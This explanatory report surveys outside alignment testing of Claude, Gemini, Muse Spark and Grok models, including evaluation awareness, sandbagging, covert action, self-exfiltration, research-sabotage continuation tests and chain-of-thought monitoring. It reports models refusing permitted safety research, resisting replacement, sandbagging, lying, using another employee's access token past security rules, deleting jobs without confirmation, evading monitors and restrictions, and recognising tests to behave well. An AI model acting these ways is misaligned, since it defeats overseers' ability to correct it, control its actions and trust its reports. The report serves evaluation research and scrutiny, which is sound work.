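In September 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo and UK AISI late snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of an early one. Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots and the released model on the behaviours the two groups had studied, so this time the outside results applied to the released model.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much better than for Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 showed no strategic deception on Apollo's tasks, where comparison models reached rates of up to 12%. It schemed only rarely and under strong prompting, and it never escalated as the Opus 4 snapshot had. UK AISI ran scenarios in which the model learned that it would be replaced, and found that it acted to preserve itself 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo's clearest bad result was that Sonnet 4.5 sandbagged, strategically underperforming when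 it found clues that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge.

The good results are hard to interpret because the model often recognised the tests. It referred unambiguously to being evaluated in 58% of Apollo's cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In some cases it was more likely to be honest when its chain of thought showed that it suspected a test, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low deception rate. In UK AISI's testing, the model said it was being tested in only 16.6% of scenarios, so the rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

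Anthropic had the same difficulty. When it ran about 52,000 prompts from its blackmail scenarios and related ones, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice, but it was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes it telling an automated auditor, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic found similar remarks in the model's training records, mostly from exercises that resembled alignment tests. These exercises may have taught the model to recognise tests as well as to behave better.

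### UK AISI's tests for research sabotage

UK AISI next tested whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. This matters more than most invented scenarios because companies already use models for such work, and a model that sabotaged it could make its successors more dangerous. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

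They built the tests on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. Sonnet 4.5 played this role throughout. To make the setting more realistic, UK AISI imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as employees inside Anthropic might use it. Each scenario combined four elements:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing self-preservation in a model or improving its mathematics
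- the activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or another one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

If the tested model refused or suspected a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but staff read a sample of these and judged every run in it a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused openly to help, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was worth protecting or that an AI should not take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to format some text for the study itself. Open refusal is much less dangerous than covert damage, but it leaves fewer runs in which sabotage could have appeared.

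Differences in access can distort comparisons between developers, as the test-awareness figures show. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, and GPT-5 never did. But UK AISI could read the Claude models' full chain of thought and not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also wrote less while it worked. GPT-5 may therefore have suspected a test just as often without the testers seeing it.

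Souly and colleagues also gave the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked correctly 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, which involve higher stakes. The tests would also miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

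UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work on the three Claude models as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". The collaboration gave the institute better access than it had to GPT-5 and meant that Claude received more of this kind of scrutiny.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo had received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic published a summary of the testing that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but it "observed high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which it expected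 to take a significant amount of time. According to the summary, the testing should not be treated as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

This should not count as a pass, because a deceptive model that recognises nearly every test can produce the same clean record as a well-aligned one. Finding no problem is informative only if the tests had a reasonable chance of exposing one, and Apollo did not think its tests did. Yet in a simple count of Apollo's misalignment findings, Opus 4.6 scores zero, the same as a model that had convincingly passed every test.

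Apollo reached much the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra seven months later, but OpenAI's system card included results alongside the warning, so the two cards look very different.

The LessWrong essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating Apollo's missing assessment as a non-event. The criticism is partly fair, because the system card's abstract calls Opus 4.6 "well-aligned" without mentioning Apollo. But the card discusses the episode in a separate section, and Anthropic also investigated evaluation awareness itself. It suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and reran some of its own evaluations. It estimated that an Opus 4.6 much less aware of being tested would behave only slightly worse, and still substantially better than Opus 4.1. This is useful evidence, though it comes from the developer.

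Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), which reviewed the report, Anthropic cited external testing as one reason to believe that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. UK AISI's results can lend some support to that claim, but Apollo's testing cannot, by Apollo's own account.

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot and again found no research sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo had reported "high levels", but it used different environments, and UK AISI had worked hard to make its own look real. When UK AISI showed each model a test and a real conversation side by side, Opus 4.6 identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, so it was better at recognising tests even though it mentioned them less.

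Outside testing seems to have led to fewer refusals. Opus 4.5 refused safety research in 60% of UK AISI's interactions, and Opus 4.6 refused in 26%. By then Anthropic had built its own test for the kind of refusal UK AISI had found.

### UK AISI continues, Apollo does not

As of August 2026, Apollo Research's list of system cards had no Anthropic entry after Opus 4.6, and neither of the major Claude system cards from that summer has a section on Apollo. If Apollo tested those models privately, no results were made public.

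UK AISI became the main outside tester of Claude's alignment. It tested Claude Mythos 5 for the June 2026 system card and Claude Opus 5 for the July one, and reran its tests on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview for comparison. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public with extra safeguards. However, UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

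None of these models sabotaged safety research unprompted. UK AISI therefore added a harder test. It gives the model a fabricated record of the model's earlier work, which already contains sabotage, and checks whether the model continues the sabotage. The table gives the results Anthropic published in June and July, along with how often each model partly refused to help with safety research.

| Model | Continued sabotage, June | Continued sabotage, July | Partly refused, June | Partly refused, July |
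|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 1.7% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 0.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 14% | 13.6% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | – | 0.1% | – | 11.1% |

Mythos 5 stands out because its reasoning and visible output diverged in 69% of the cases where it continued the sabotage and the fabricated record included reasoning. UK AISI treats this divergence as covert behaviour. Opus 5, released six weeks later, continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples. Whether "Claude" persists in sabotage therefore depends heavily on the model, even among models released within months of each other.

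The June figure for Mythos 5 comes from a checkpoint and the July figure from the released version. The two nearly match, so in this case testing the checkpoint gave a good estimate for the released model. The refusal rates are less stable. Those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 fell sharply between June and July, even though UK AISI tested the released versions both times. Neither card explains the drop. A difference of a few points between two models' refusal rates may therefore mean very little.

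UK AISI is unsure what the continuation test implies for real use, where a model may never encounter a fabricated record of its own sabotage. But a similar situation could arise if a model started with a small misaligned action and then escalated, or if one misaligned copy passed its work to another.

To make the scenarios more realistic, UK AISI used methods it was developing with Anthropic, which require seeing the probabilities the model assigns to parts of its output. Charnock and colleagues would count this as grey-box access, which ordinary customers do not get. UK AISI now depends on Anthropic for part of its testing method as well as for the model. The methods worked in one respect, since Mythos 5 never mentioned a test in the unprompted scenarios, but Opus 5 could still pick out UK AISI's imitation of a real session 95% of the time when asked.

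The other outside evidence about alignment in the June card comes from Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending machine businesses and tells them that only the most profitable agents will stay in operation. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its reasoning, it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and went ahead anyway. However, it refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. It also recognised that the customers were not real, so the test, like UK AISI's simulated hacking exercise with GPT-6 Astra, does not show how the model would act if it believed the harm was real.

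Most other outside testers in the Claude system cards examined risks other than misalignment. CAISI tested Opus 4.6 for biological and hacking risks. METR assessed Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte looked at biological risks.

### What Anthropic finds in its own tests

Anthropic's own alignment tests are far larger than anything an outsider can run in three days. For Opus 5, Anthropic had language models carry out about 3,200 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. So much testing will turn up misbehaviour that a short outside test would miss, and Anthropic publishes examples. In one, security rules block a tool that Mythos 5 needs. It finds another employee's access token and uses it, despite calling this "ethically questionable" in its reasoning. In another, Opus 5 is reminded to get fresh confirmation before deleting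 anything, but it treats an earlier request as sufficient and deletes 120 jobs.

Anthropic can also monitor its employees' use of a model before release to see how the model behaves in real work. It found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model made them to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Outside testers rarely get this kind of evidence, which doesn't raise the doubts that simulations do.

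Anthropic chooses the scenarios for its internal audit, writes the scoring rules and decides which examples to publish, and Claude models do much of the investigating and grading. Anthropic has an interest in good scores, so its unflattering findings are more believable than its flattering ones. Its claim that Opus 5 is its most aligned model to date is based mainly on this audit, though UK AISI's continuation test also supports it.

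A comparison in the June card suggests that Claude is not unusually badly behaved, despite the headlines. UK AISI and the non-profit Meridian Labs, which now maintains Petri, ran Petri on models from several developers, with graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models as the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly every measure. However, Anthropic created Petri. The Claude models also voiced somewhat more evaluation awareness, so their good behaviour may be partly due to recognising the test.

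## Google: a late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and unnamed testers for Gemini 3 Pro

OpenAI and Anthropic usually name their outside testers, even when their cards report little of what the testers found. Google has published an outside finding about deception without naming the testers. In spring 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model, three weeks before publishing any safety report on it.

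### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to everyone on 25 March 2025, labelled "Experimental". It promoted the model as its most capable yet but published nothing about safety testing. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later, as Nolan and Kahn noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model.

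According to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Gemini's head of product said on 3 April that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental". On 16 April Google launched a "Preview" version, which PauseAI regards as essentially the same model, and published a card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not identify them. In the technical reports that followed, up to June, it still did not name them or state whether any government had taken part.

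Google's defence is partly reasonable, since developers need a way to try out unfinished products. But anyone could use this one, and Google said it had tested the model before launch. The "experimental" label doesn't explain why Google could not publish the results the same day. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and Fortune reported that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. If developers decide which releases count, they can technically keep their promises while the public uses a model it knows almost nothing about.

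In July 2023, Google pledged at the White House to publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar commitments when it signed up to a G7 code that October and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". This accusation is weak, because a company can assess a model without publishing the assessment, and Google said it had tested this one. The second is to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all". This accusation is stronger, because a company that uses no outside testers has to say so, and Google did not answer when reporters asked. The commitments allow secrecy where openness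 would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it is hard to see how naming a government institute would do either.

Google later said that UK AISI had received the model only after its public release, so any findings came too late to influence the launch. Lawmakers criticised the company in an open letter. Because the commitments were voluntary, critics could embarrass Google but not force it to comply.

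Critics also faulted the card for how little it contained. Google replied that it would publish a more complete report "once per model family", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) puts the next such report after the general release of the 2.5 series. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, feared that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for work such as coding. These versions can behave very differently from the original model.

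### What outsiders found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google published a much fuller account of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) measures the model against "critical capability levels", which are thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The levels cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google treats misalignment as an "exploratory" extra area, with thresholds but no explicit rule for how much risk is acceptable.

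Outside testers, whom Google did not name, examined misalignment in two ways. They first tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, working as an AI researcher inside a company, could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging research on its successors. It was better at this kind of sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage that took several steps. The testers thought it probably could not cause catastrophic harm this way on its own, and Google's experts agreed.

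They then measured how likely the model was to deceive, scheme or sabotage when doing so could give it an advantage. In some tests, they checked whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done. In others, they simulated AI research inside a company and checked whether the model would sabotage the work when nobody was monitoring it. The testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

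Google published no rate, no number of runs and no description of the circumstances. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the runs or nearly all of them. Readers can't tell whether the prompts pushed the model towards a goal, as many of Apollo's did with Claude Opus 4, or how often Gemini suspected a test. Google also doesn't compare the result with those for Gemini 2.5 Pro or any other developer's model. Rates of covert behaviour for Gemini have to come from later studies of several model families. Google gives no result for the tests of whether the model would sabotage research while unmonitored. Perhaps the testers found nothing, but that would also have been worth reporting.

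The table sets this finding beside the other outside results in the same document.

| Area | What the outsiders tested | What they found | Figures Google published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Scenarios in which experts tried to extract dangerous help | Saves time for trained users, but has little or even negative value for others | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for misuse | A grade on a four-step scale |
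| Hacking | Realistic attack scenarios | Faster than people on some tasks, weaker on hard ones | None |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | Large-scale questioning | Few overtly harmful answers | About 75,000 prompts, but no rate |
| Ability to sabotage AI research | A suite of sabotage tasks | More able than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent | None |
| Propensity to deceive or sabotage | Settings where misbehaviour brings an advantage | Substantial strategic deception in limited circumstances | None |

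Google gave no success or failure rates for any of the outside tests, so there is little reason to think it was especially vague about deception in order to hide it. But the missing rate matters more for deception, because Google reports no test of its own for whether Gemini misleads users about its work. For hacking, Google does report its own result. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models.

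The nearest thing is a test of manipulation, in which a chatbot plays a user who has to make a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had only asked it to help the user decide. Google doesn't give rates here either. In a separate study with 610 people, Google found no significant difference in how much the two models could change beliefs or behaviour.

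The outside testers had worked with a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google considered their results still valid because the final version showed no material change in capability. Comparing capability is a sensible way to check whether results about hacking skill still hold, but a poor way to check results about honesty. Further training made Claude Opus 4 scheme less in some of Apollo's tests, and capability scores would not have revealed that change. Gemini 3 Pro could likewise have become more or less deceptive between the two versions.

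### Google's case that the deception was not dangerous

Google's experts reviewed the deception tests and concluded that the behaviour might affect "user experience" in rare situations when customers use the model as an agent. They considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

This judgement depends on tests that Google's researchers published earlier in 2025. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a forbidden objective without raising suspicion. In one, the model is a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. The situational awareness tests measure whether a model understands its own set-up well enough to use it. In one,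 a setting limits the model's output length but the task requires a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own configuration.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Overall, it performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, but it did much worse on one of the stealth challenges. (Google gives the number of stealth challenges as five in one passage and four elsewhere.)

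These results are compatible with the outsiders' finding, because the outsiders tested whether Gemini tends to deceive, while Google tested whether it could do so under supervision without getting caught. A model that lies readily but clumsily would produce both sets of results, and Google is probably right that such a model is unlikely to cause a disaster. But a customer who leaves an agent to work for hours and then reads only its summary may not notice even a clumsy lie, such as an invented result. That could be expensive for the customer and still fall far below what Google counts as severe harm.

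Google's reasoning also assumes that the model did its best, since a model that sandbagged would get equally low scores. A plan to fail on purpose would probably have shown up in the model's chain of thought, because Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output.

### How the testers became known

As soon as the report appeared, the blogger thezvi questioned why Google had withheld the testers' names, and argued that known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts of Google's account at the time of release.

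Google named some of the testers within weeks. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), a Google DeepMind post, listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that test Google's models, "including Gemini 3". Google also named the three in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

The deception result probably came from Apollo, but this is uncertain because Isaac and Larter do not match testers to findings, and they end their list of testers with "and more". Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, and it later tested GPT-5.3-Codex for the ability to sabotage AI research, as the unnamed testers had done with Gemini.

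That would help explain why Apollo's public list of system cards is shorter than you would expect from its claim to have worked for all major labs. As of August 2026 the list had no Gemini entry, so a reader could easily conclude that Apollo has never tested a Gemini model. Some of the work missing from the list may have appeared in a safety report without Apollo's name on it.

Publishing a finding without naming the tester is partial disclosure. In some ways, Google's sentence is more informative than the signed ones. Google said that Gemini 3 Pro deceived, whereas Apollo's signed summary for GPT-5.6 Sol only compared that model with earlier ones. But while the Gemini testers were anonymous, readers could not look up their methods, their results for other developers' models or their financial ties to Google, and journalists could not ask them whether "certain limited circumstances" was a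 fair description.

Some testers have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly those who work on nuclear or biological weapons. Those reasons almost certainly didn't apply to Apollo, since Google named it soon afterwards.

### Google's terms

Outside groups chose their own methods for testing Gemini 3 Pro, but Google reviewed the findings and wrote the published account. Google DeepMind does not mention any right for testers to check the wording or publish their own results in its description of this arrangement. OpenAI at least lets testers check its summaries for factual errors.

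Google also decides how much weight to give an outside result. It checked whether the findings were consistent with its own tests, and concluded that they confirmed its approach was effective. Agreement between the two sets of results is reassuring for hacking, where both sides ran tests. But outside testers are most useful when they find something the company did not look for, and then the company has no result of its own to compare. Google's staff decided how serious the deception finding was, and nobody outside the company could see the evidence they used.

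Google has made no general promise to use outside testers. On its page about the framework, Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". The agreement with UK AISI that Isaac and Larter announced goes somewhat further and includes shared access to models and data, joint publications, and research on monitoring the chain of thought. But these are research plans, and they do not commit Google to publishing what the institute finds in each new Gemini model.

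### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4

In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls its most advanced model for complex tasks. The card is short, and according to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary of them. A reader would have learned little from the summary about whether the deception found in Gemini 3 Pro had become more or less common.

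Google's rules for updates may be part of the reason. After the first release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind does another risk assessment only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Its routine checks on new versions cover behaviour as well as skill, but a version that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would not clearly meet that condition.

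The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first gave the model to trusted cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 and also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the current version of the model's card 13 October, about when Google made the model widely available, so this time the public did not have to wait weeks for a card.

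Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon went first to selected cybersecurity experts and used the same layers of safeguards as Argon. Google's list of cards had no Carbon entry between Argon's entry and one dated 5 November. A restricted release is a better reason to delay a card than an "experimental" label on a product anyone can use, but it still lets Google decide when the card is due.

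Google published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent testing and separate sections on what outsiders found about weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also has a long chapter on loss of control, a category that includes misalignment. That chapter's assessments of dangerous capabilities have no such section on outside tests, though outside findings could still appear in the general section or in the chapter's new alignment assessment, which covers cheating and overreach. Misalignment gets far more space than it did for Gemini 3 Pro, but outside testing of it is still less prominent than outside testing of misuse.

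Longer model cards have not always made the results clearer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains of scores with no explanation of what they mean. He also accuses Google of switching its comparison model between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always comes out ahead.

According to the summary that thezvi quotes, Google can no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness that could let it undermine or evade human oversight. This is the most important change since Gemini 3 Pro. In 2025 Google argued that deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was bad at both. Its argument now depends much more on safeguards, including a system that monitors its agents' actions and chains of thought. Argon's reasoning is readable by default. When it has a motive to defeat this monitoring, it often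 can, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. An outside estimate of how often Argon deceives would therefore be more useful than the same estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

It would also be harder to get, because Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models. thezvi quotes a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) and decides against it. Its stated reason was that it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently when it doesn't expect to be written about.

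Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* describes a late October 2026 test of the released model by the outside testing group Trajectory Labs, which found that Argon agents repeatedly got round their restrictions.

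## Meta, xAI and the developers whose models outsiders test mainly after release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have let outsiders look for deception in their models before release, though they publish the results very differently. Other large developers rarely do. Meta first published such results in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI arranged an outside audit of scheming but did not publish the outcome. The best-known Chinese developers and the French company Mistral have reported no such tests, so most of what outsiders know about their models comes from the released versions.

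### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Until 2026, Meta's main models were the Llama family, which anyone could download. Its card for Llama 4, from April 2025, covers child safety, hacking and help with weapons. Meta mentioned working with subject-matter experts but named no outside tester and reported no test for scheming. Outsiders could partly fill that gap by testing the models themselves. Llama 3.1 was one of the six models in Apollo's December 2024 study and among those that schemed.

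Muse Spark, the first in a new family of Meta models, came out in spring 2026. Meta kept its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private and at first offered it only inside its own assistant, without an API. Outsiders therefore needed Meta's help to run large automated tests. Meta gave Apollo access and described the results in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages.

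| What Apollo tested | What the model was given | Result Meta published |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | A goal, without strong pressure to pursue it | 8% on average, 30% on the worst task |
| Sandbagging | No goal, but an explanation of how scores affect deployment | 32% rate of underperformance |
| Disabling oversight | Strong incentives to pursue a goal its developers oppose, and the location of the monitoring settings | "Significant rates", without a figure |
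| Self-exfiltration (copying itself to another server) | A strongly worded goal, and news that a successor is already running on a server it can reach | "Often", without a figure |
| Sabotage of AI research | A direct instruction to sabotage, with nobody monitoring | Completed several short tasks |

In the sabotage test, Apollo told the model to train another model to behave maliciously, so the test measures only skill. The tests of disabling oversight and self-exfiltration give the model much of its motive for those actions.

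The results for covert action and sandbagging are more informative. Apollo counts an action as covert if the model strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information. The 30% figure comes from impossible coding tasks that Muse Spark falsely claimed to have finished. In another test, it lied 15% of the time when a subagent (another AI agent helping with the task) wanted it to. In the sandbagging test, Apollo gave the model no goal, a design it had earlier called its only clean measure of propensity. Muse Spark still underperformed in about a third of cases, and did so more often in a version where Apollo did give it a goal to pursue at all costs.

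Meta's own sandbagging test produced a much smaller effect. Meta told the model that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise, then asked it questions about biology and chemistry. Its score fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a significant drop on two of six question sets. Its score on general knowledge did not change. The model's reasoning included plans to hide or limit its ability in 15.2% of samples under this threat, compared with 2.2% under the mildest version of the threat.

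Meta calls this emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging, but writes in its summary that it did not find enough evidence of spontaneous sandbagging in its tests of dangerous abilities. The statements are compatible because Meta's ordinary tests contain no threats and the model almost never mentioned being tested in them. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that Muse Spark sandbagged when it had a reason to.

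Meta rated the risk of losing control of Muse Spark as "moderate or lower", mainly because the model was bad at hiding what it did. In one set of 26 challenges, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. It managed both in 36.2% of runs without a monitor, 8.8% when a monitor watched its actions, and under 2% when the monitor could also read its chain of thought. Google had made a similar argument about Gemini 3 Pro. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model that is bad at concealment, but developers have to check it again whenever the model improves.

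### The highest evaluation awareness Apollo had seen

Apollo Research reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness of any model it had observed. The model often called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo itself, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell real alignment from gaming the tests, so the 8% rate of covert action may be too low. Meta gives no figure for how often Muse Spark recognised Apollo's tests, so readers cannot tell how far its rate exceeded the previous highest.

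The record covers only the models Apollo has tested, and a Grok or DeepSeek model might show more awareness if Apollo tested it. The record also includes only the awareness that a model puts in writing. When Meta asked models directly whether a task was a test, Muse Spark recognised 43% of the tests, about as many as GPT-5.4 (44%) and far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro (90%). On the tasks most like Apollo's, those about loss of control, Muse Spark recognised 66%, GPT-5.4 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 98%. Muse Spark may therefore be unusual mainly because it so often writes that a task may be a test. That makes its good behaviour harder to trust, but a model that recognised as many tests without writing so would be worse, because testers wouldn't know they had a problem.

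Muse Spark may have set the record because Meta was a newcomer to outside testing. Suspicion of an evaluation appeared in 17.6% of the model's samples from public benchmarks but only 1.0% from Meta's unpublished ones. (Meta's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.) Meta suggests that the training data included material about the public tests, or that the internal ones looked more realistic. By 2026, the web held several years of writing about scheming tests, much of it by Apollo. If a developer waits until then for its first outside test, its model will probably have learned a lot about such tests in training.

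It also leaves outsiders without results to compare. Apollo could follow the results for OpenAI's models from o1 onwards. Before Apollo tested Muse Spark, no outsider had found evaluation awareness in the Muse family, but this was no evidence that the models lacked it.

To see whether the awareness mattered, Meta compared samples in which the model voiced suspicion with samples in which it did not. It found a significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations and concluded that there was only limited evidence of an effect. In all three, the model did better when it voiced suspicion. For example, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time instead of 57%, and it made up details about missing images 14% of the time instead of 32%.

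The other evaluations provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being tested in only three samples of the sycophancy test (telling users what they want to hear) and 12 samples of a test for cheating at coding, too few to detect any but a very large effect. None of the nine evaluations for which Meta published this comparison tests for scheming. Meta also concedes that something else about a question could both prompt suspicion and change the answer. Its comparison doesn't settle whether Muse Spark behaved well in Apollo's tests because it recognized that it was being tested.

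### Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Wonder

Meta also ran a public benchmark based on Anthropic's blackmail scenario, whose 234 samples include corporate espionage and lethal actions. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 51%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did.

Ten weeks later, Muse Spark 1.1 did so in only 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta had said it was working to reduce this kind of self-preservation, and the training may have succeeded. But researchers had published the scenarios in 2025, so the model may have learned to handle those scenarios without becoming more trustworthy in others. Apollo's private tests could help show which explanation is right. As of August 2026, Apollo's public list had no entry for version 1.1.

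A second outside test would have been more useful than the first. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 55% on tests of how well it understands its own set-up, up from 29%, and passed two of four stealth challenges instead of one. These results weakened Meta's argument that the model was too clumsy to escape oversight. Meta also opened 1.1 through an API to outside developers, who could then build it into autonomous agents.

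Muse Wonder followed in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta called the model its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with additional safety evaluations soon. Unlike Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta published a card that covered loss of control, but it made the alignment claim before publishing the full evidence.

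Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed Muse by several months for safety checks, and he called for a wide network of outside evaluators across the industry, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Apollo's test of Muse Spark is good evidence that he means it, though so far it is one test of one model.

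### How xAI tests Grok for honesty

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. Like Google, it had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared in August. The only outside testing it mentions is of hacking, where testers judged Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack.

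For deception, xAI relied on its own run of MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The test has three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. For example, the prompt might make it the press officer of a company that wants to deny a data leak.
2. In a separate conversation without that pressure, the tester asks what the model believes about the same fact.
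3. The tester compares the two answers. If the model consistently believes that the leak happened but told the press that it did not, the answer counts as a lie.

Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, even though xAI had told it in the system prompt to be honest. xAI reports that the rate was higher without that instruction.

xAI gave this number a lot of weight. Its risk framework of August 2025 allowed a model's release, as far as misalignment was concerned, if the model lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Soon afterwards, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied on 71.9% of the questions. It argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That is a strange defence, since a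 coding agent can act on its user's files and a chatbot usually can't.

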